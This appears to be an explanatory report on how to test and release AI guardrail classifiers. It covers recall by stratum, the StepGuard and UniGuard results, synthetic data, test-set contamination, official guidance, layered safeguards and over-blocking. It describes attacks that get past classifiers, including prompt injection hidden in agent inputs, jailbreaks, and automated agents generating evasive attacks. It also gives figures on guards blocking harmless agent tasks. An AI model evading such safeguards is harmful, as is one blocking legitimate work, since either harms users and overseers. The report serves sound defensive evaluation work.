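If the company instead releases the classifier for whichever strata pass, it needs a stricter confidence level. If recall were just below 90% in every stratum, about one of the 20 would be expected to pass by luck, and the company would release the classifier for that stratum. A simple correction is to divide the 5% chance of passing by luck by the number of strata, which means using a 99.75% lower bound for each. If the classifier catches 190 of 200 harmful examples in a stratum, that bound is about 89%, so the stratum no longer passes.

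Using fewer strata reduces the amount of testing needed, but combining very different inputs can hide a failure. The company could use large samples for the strata where a miss would do the most harm and accept a lower standard for minor harms.

### StepGuard's 1,000 added examples

Collecting training data for a stratum where a classifier failed is worthwhile only if it fixes the failure. *StepGuard* tests this directly with a classifier that checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them. The classifier scored an F1 of 93.0 on TS-Bench-Dojo, which concentrates on instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. On TS-Bench-Harm, where the harmful intent is explicit, it scored 75.2, below the 82.3 scored by Llama Guard 3, an ordinary content classifier.

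The researchers suspected that the training data contained too little explicit harmful intent, so they added 1,000 such examples from ProGuard's data to the last stage of training. F1 rose by 7.8 points on TS-Bench-Harm, to 83.0, and fell by only 0.2 on TS-Bench-Dojo. The loss may have been somewhat larger, since the paper's average accuracies imply a fall of about 1.4 points on TS-Bench-Dojo, although this doesn't quite fit the F1 scores.

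This is good evidence that a small amount of well-chosen data can help. But the researchers didn't test adding 1,000 examples of kinds already in the data, so some of the gain could come simply from having more data. They also used TS-Bench-Harm both to find the weakness and to test the fix.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that developers don't always need to collect missing data. The researchers trained one version of the model on two sources of risk and another on all eight, using the same number of examples for each version. On the six sources that only the second version was trained on, the first version's F1 was 78.1 and the second's was 80.7, up from 35.6 before this training. The second version also scored 4 points higher on the two sources used to train both, so lacking examples of the other six seems to have done little harm in itself. A developer who tested first could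 have avoided collecting them.

Harmless training examples can matter as much as harmful ones. When the training data included legitimate uses of the tools that appeared in unsafe traces, F1 on TS-Bench-Harm rose from 69.2 to 75.2, with no increase in the number of examples. Without such examples, a classifier can learn to treat the tool itself as a sign of danger.

### The same case in five formats

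The training that improved the smallest Qwen3Guard so much on agent traces filled a gap in the formats of its data. Pham and colleagues presented 1,000 cases from WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat as prompts, responses, conversations, single-agent traces and multi-agent traces. For example, a request to leak private data could become a conversation that builds up to the request, or a trace in which one agent ignores a privacy flag. The classifier also learned to form similar internal representations of different versions of a case when they had the same label.

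These are the F1 scores before and after the training that produced UniGuard:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent traces) | 9.8 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agent traces judged under a given policy) | 4.3 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench (interactions judged under a given policy) | 56.7 | 74.9 |
| Eight tests on prompts and responses, average | 78.4 | 78.0 |

The average gain on the first three tests was 45 points, or about 32 without the special training objectives. Scores on the eight ordinary tests fell by about one point at most. Leaving single-agent traces out of the training data lowered F1 on ATBench by only 4 points, probably because the multi-agent traces partly made up for them.

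The repair is less complete than these gains suggest. The scores that *StepGuard* reports for other classifiers on ATBench imply that at most 49% of its traces are unsafe. A classifier that flagged every trace could have an F1 of up to about 65, almost as high as UniGuard's. Part of UniGuard's improvement may therefore come from flagging many more traces, including safe ones. UniGuard probably did learn to distinguish some unsafe traces from safe ones, since its F1 was 75.0 on the 73% of traces it decided with enough confidence. An operator would still need to check its recall and false-positive rate separately before releasing it.

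Pham and colleagues also added training data based on policies from PolicyGuardBench's own training set. F1 rose by another 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench but by only 0.4 on DynaBench, which also requires the classifier to follow a given policy. Training on data from the same source as a test can raise the score on that test without improving the underlying skill much.

### Data from a single generator

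Both projects relied heavily on data written by language models. Real examples of agents doing harm are rare, while generated ones are easy to produce and can come in matched pairs. StepGuard's training data includes safe and unsafe traces that share the same beginning and differ only from the risky action onward, which leaves fewer shortcuts for a model to learn.

Synthetic data can fill a gap in a dataset only if the generator can produce the missing requests. Suppose it can reproduce 70% of the ways people make a certain kind of harmful request. A classifier trained on its output catches 98% of those and 50% of the others, so its recall is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 83.6%. A million more examples from the same generator could raise this to 85% at most, because recall on the others would stay at 50%. If the test prompts also come from the generator, measured recall will be 98%, and the stratum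 will pass even though its actual recall is 83.6%.

Generating data can also create new gaps. In *StepGuard*, a single model, GLM-5.1, planned the scenarios, played the agent and simulated most of the tools. Software and another round of model checks then removed traces that seemed faulty. Of the 10,815 traces that remained, 63% involved instructions hidden in outside data and only 2% involved malicious users or jailbreaks. This imbalance may be why the classifier is weak on explicit harmful intent.

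Retelling existing cases in new formats adds variety in format but no new harms. UniGuard's training set, for example, contains almost 8,500 items but only 1,000 underlying cases. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that generated traces may be simpler than those from real agent systems and may carry over biases from the source datasets and the generator.

The best safeguard is to test the classifier on data from an independent source. After training, the StepGuard researchers took 100 agent traces from an NVIDIA dataset and labelled them by hand, without using them to choose any settings. The classifier was right on 82% of them, close to its 83% average on public benchmarks of complete traces, so its training had carried over to the new source. It caught 44 of the 50 unsafe traces. Under the release rule, the lower bound on that catch rate is about 78%, and the company would need more test data.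 The classifier also flagged 12 of the 50 safe traces, which would rule it out for most products. The paper reports these results only for versions without the 1,000 added examples, so there is still no independent test of that repair.

### When a test set stops being independent

Many developers retrain their classifiers repeatedly. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a security conference talk, describes a typical loop. Software agents generate new attacks on the current classifier. The attacks that get through and the harmless prompts it wrongly blocks become training data for the next version. The new version replaces the old one only if recall does not drop and false positives stay within a set limit.

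Such a loop can keep a classifier up to date, but it can also make its test set a less reliable measure of performance. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of 100 test prompts. The developers study the misses, write similar training examples and retrain, and the new version misses only two. Its 98% recall partly reflects how well the new examples covered those particular misses. A fresh set of 100 prompts would contain other misses that nobody had studied, and recall on it might be 88%.

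The score can be misleading even if nobody looks at the individual misses. Suppose the developers train 20 versions, all with a true recall of 88%, and test each on the same 100 prompts. Each version has about a 0.5% chance of catching the 96 prompts needed for release. If the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 10%. In practice the errors will overlap, which lowers that chance, but choosing the best of many versions still favours those that scored well by luck.

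The loop therefore needs at least three sets of data that never enter training:

1. Harmful inputs in every important stratum, collected by people or from a source that the attack-generating agents don't use.
2. Ordinary harmless traffic. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, the classifier has to pass about 3,000 harmless inputs without flagging any.
3. A recent sample of real inputs, renewed for each release, because the other two sets go out of date.

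The people who train the classifier should learn only whether each version passed. If they plan up to ten attempts on the same test set, they can keep the total risk of passing an inadequate version by chance below 5% by requiring 99.5% confidence each time. To show a catch rate above 90% on a set of 200 harmful inputs, the classifier would then have to catch 191, instead of the 188 required for a single attempt at 95% confidence. Once someone studies a missed input to fix the classifier, that input should move to the training data and a new one should replace it in the test set.

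The minimum recall required for release should also stay fixed. If each version only has to come within one point of the previous version's recall, ten releases could lower recall by ten points without any of them failing.

Some outside evaluators already protect their tests this way. SecureBio, which runs private evaluations for model developers, bars them from training on its tasks and reports only summary statistics so that they can't optimise for specific tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen. The programme will start with models that process images and text, so developers of text classifiers will have to arrange similar tests themselves.

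### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines on deliberate misuse, gives the most detailed official advice. It recommends that developers gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. If the remaining risk is too high, they should consider adding safeguards, taking more time to measure the risk, or limiting the deployment. The draft also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk the deployment may pose, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks. In the release rule, that could mean requiring a lower bound of 95% for requests about biological weapons. The draft's practices on safeguards and deployment set no minimum recall.

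The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. The institute recommends that outside parties gather or review the evidence, but leaves the requirements to the developer. Its later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, explains that thresholds for measured effectiveness would make release decisions more transparent, but doesn't propose any.

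*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a threshold. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the ways people could cause the harm. Testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long this takes them. The developer then estimates the risk by combining these results with a model of how much time real attackers would be willing to spend. This method is better than recall for assessing the risk from determined attackers, because it measures how hard the classifier's gaps are to find. But the argument fails if the requests aren't representative, and the paper leaves the threshold for the developer to choose.

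Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the systems' purpose, but it does not specify how much data is sufficient. Guardrail classifiers are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, so the requirement may not apply to them.

Other guidance leaves the decision open. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) helps organisations build tests around their own objectives. NAAIMES's 2026 best-practice document for evaluators, published on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that companies report false-positive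 rates on harmless prompts and performance by category of biological risk for each major way they offer a model.

None of these documents provides a number, and the 90% in the release rule is only an example. The operator has to choose a figure based on how much harm misses and false positives cause. It should choose before seeing the results, when it is less tempted to pick a standard the classifier already meets.

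### One layer among several

A developer could object that no single classifier has to be this reliable. The system that Clymer and colleagues describe also has a model trained to refuse harmful requests, separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. If two classifiers each catch 80% of harmful inputs and err independently, only 4% get past both, so it would be a mistake to hold back either one for failing to reach 90%.

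The objection is right that the whole system matters most. But the calculation depends on independent errors, and classifiers trained on the same data may miss the same inputs. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of familiar inputs and 80% of inputs in a stratum that their shared training data lacks. If that stratum makes up a fifth of harmful inputs, each classifier has an overall recall of 80%. The share that gets past both is:

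0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%

Both classifiers miss the same harmful input more than three times as often as the 4% predicted for independent errors, even though their errors are independent within each stratum. In the stratum missing from the training data, the two together catch only 36% of harmful inputs. Classifiers commonly share training data. For example, WildGuardMix contributed to the training data for GLiGuard, SIREN and UniGuard.

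Guardrail layers trained on different data can complement each other. In Liu's tests of prompt injection detectors, PIGuard did well on BIPIA and badly on AgentDojo, while Horizon-Labs did the reverse. Using both would cover each one's worst weakness, but would also combine their false positives.

Layers that don't read text may also depend on those that do. In the example system, the classifiers record each harmful request they block, and repeated suspicious requests lead to a ban. A user whose requests get past both classifiers leaves no such record. The rewards for reported jailbreaks depend less on the classifiers, since outsiders can find failures that no classifier flagged.

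The developer can test the layers together by sending the same inputs through all of them and counting those that get past every one. The release rule can then apply to the combined result in each stratum. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing most layers together but account bans separately, since constantly banning testers would slow them down. Testers instead learn when they would have lost an account, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry brief, makes no claim about the ideal mix of layers, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

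### The costs of delay and over-blocking

Waiting for better results can cause harm if the new classifier would replace a worse one. Suppose the current classifier catches 70% of harmful inputs, and the new one catches 88% but fails the rule. With 1,000 harmful inputs a month, a three-month delay lets through 540 that the new classifier would have caught. The company should switch now and keep working on the weak strata, provided the new classifier is no worse on the most serious harms and doesn't flag many more harmless inputs.

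A new product can't let anything harmful through before it launches, but delaying the launch keeps users from benefiting from it. A limited launch can give some users those benefits sooner while providing real inputs for the next test. NIST's misuse guidelines recommend considering limited launches if they don't create significant risks themselves. The company also needs to be able to react quickly. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps testing after launch and must be able to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month, a period they chose only for illustration.

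Lowering the threshold to meet the recall requirement makes the classifier flag more harmless inputs from ordinary users. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 88% to 92% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. If 100 of every million inputs are harmful, the classifier catches four more of them and flags about 20,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if each miss might help someone make a weapon, but not if the harm is a mild insult.

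False positives can disrupt agents even more when tasks take many steps. In *StepGuard*'s tests on AgentHarm, an agent completed 70.9% of harmless tasks without a guard and 52.8% with StepGuard, while its score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4. Another guard, ShieldAgent, lowered the harm score to 1.3, but the agent then completed only 18.7% of harmless tasks, which is too few for most users to keep using it.

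Over-blocking can also disproportionately affect one group, such as biologists whose normal work resembles misuse. The GovAI report recommends giving vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions and more oversight. The company could then keep a strict threshold for everyone else, but it would need to test the classifier separately for each kind of access.
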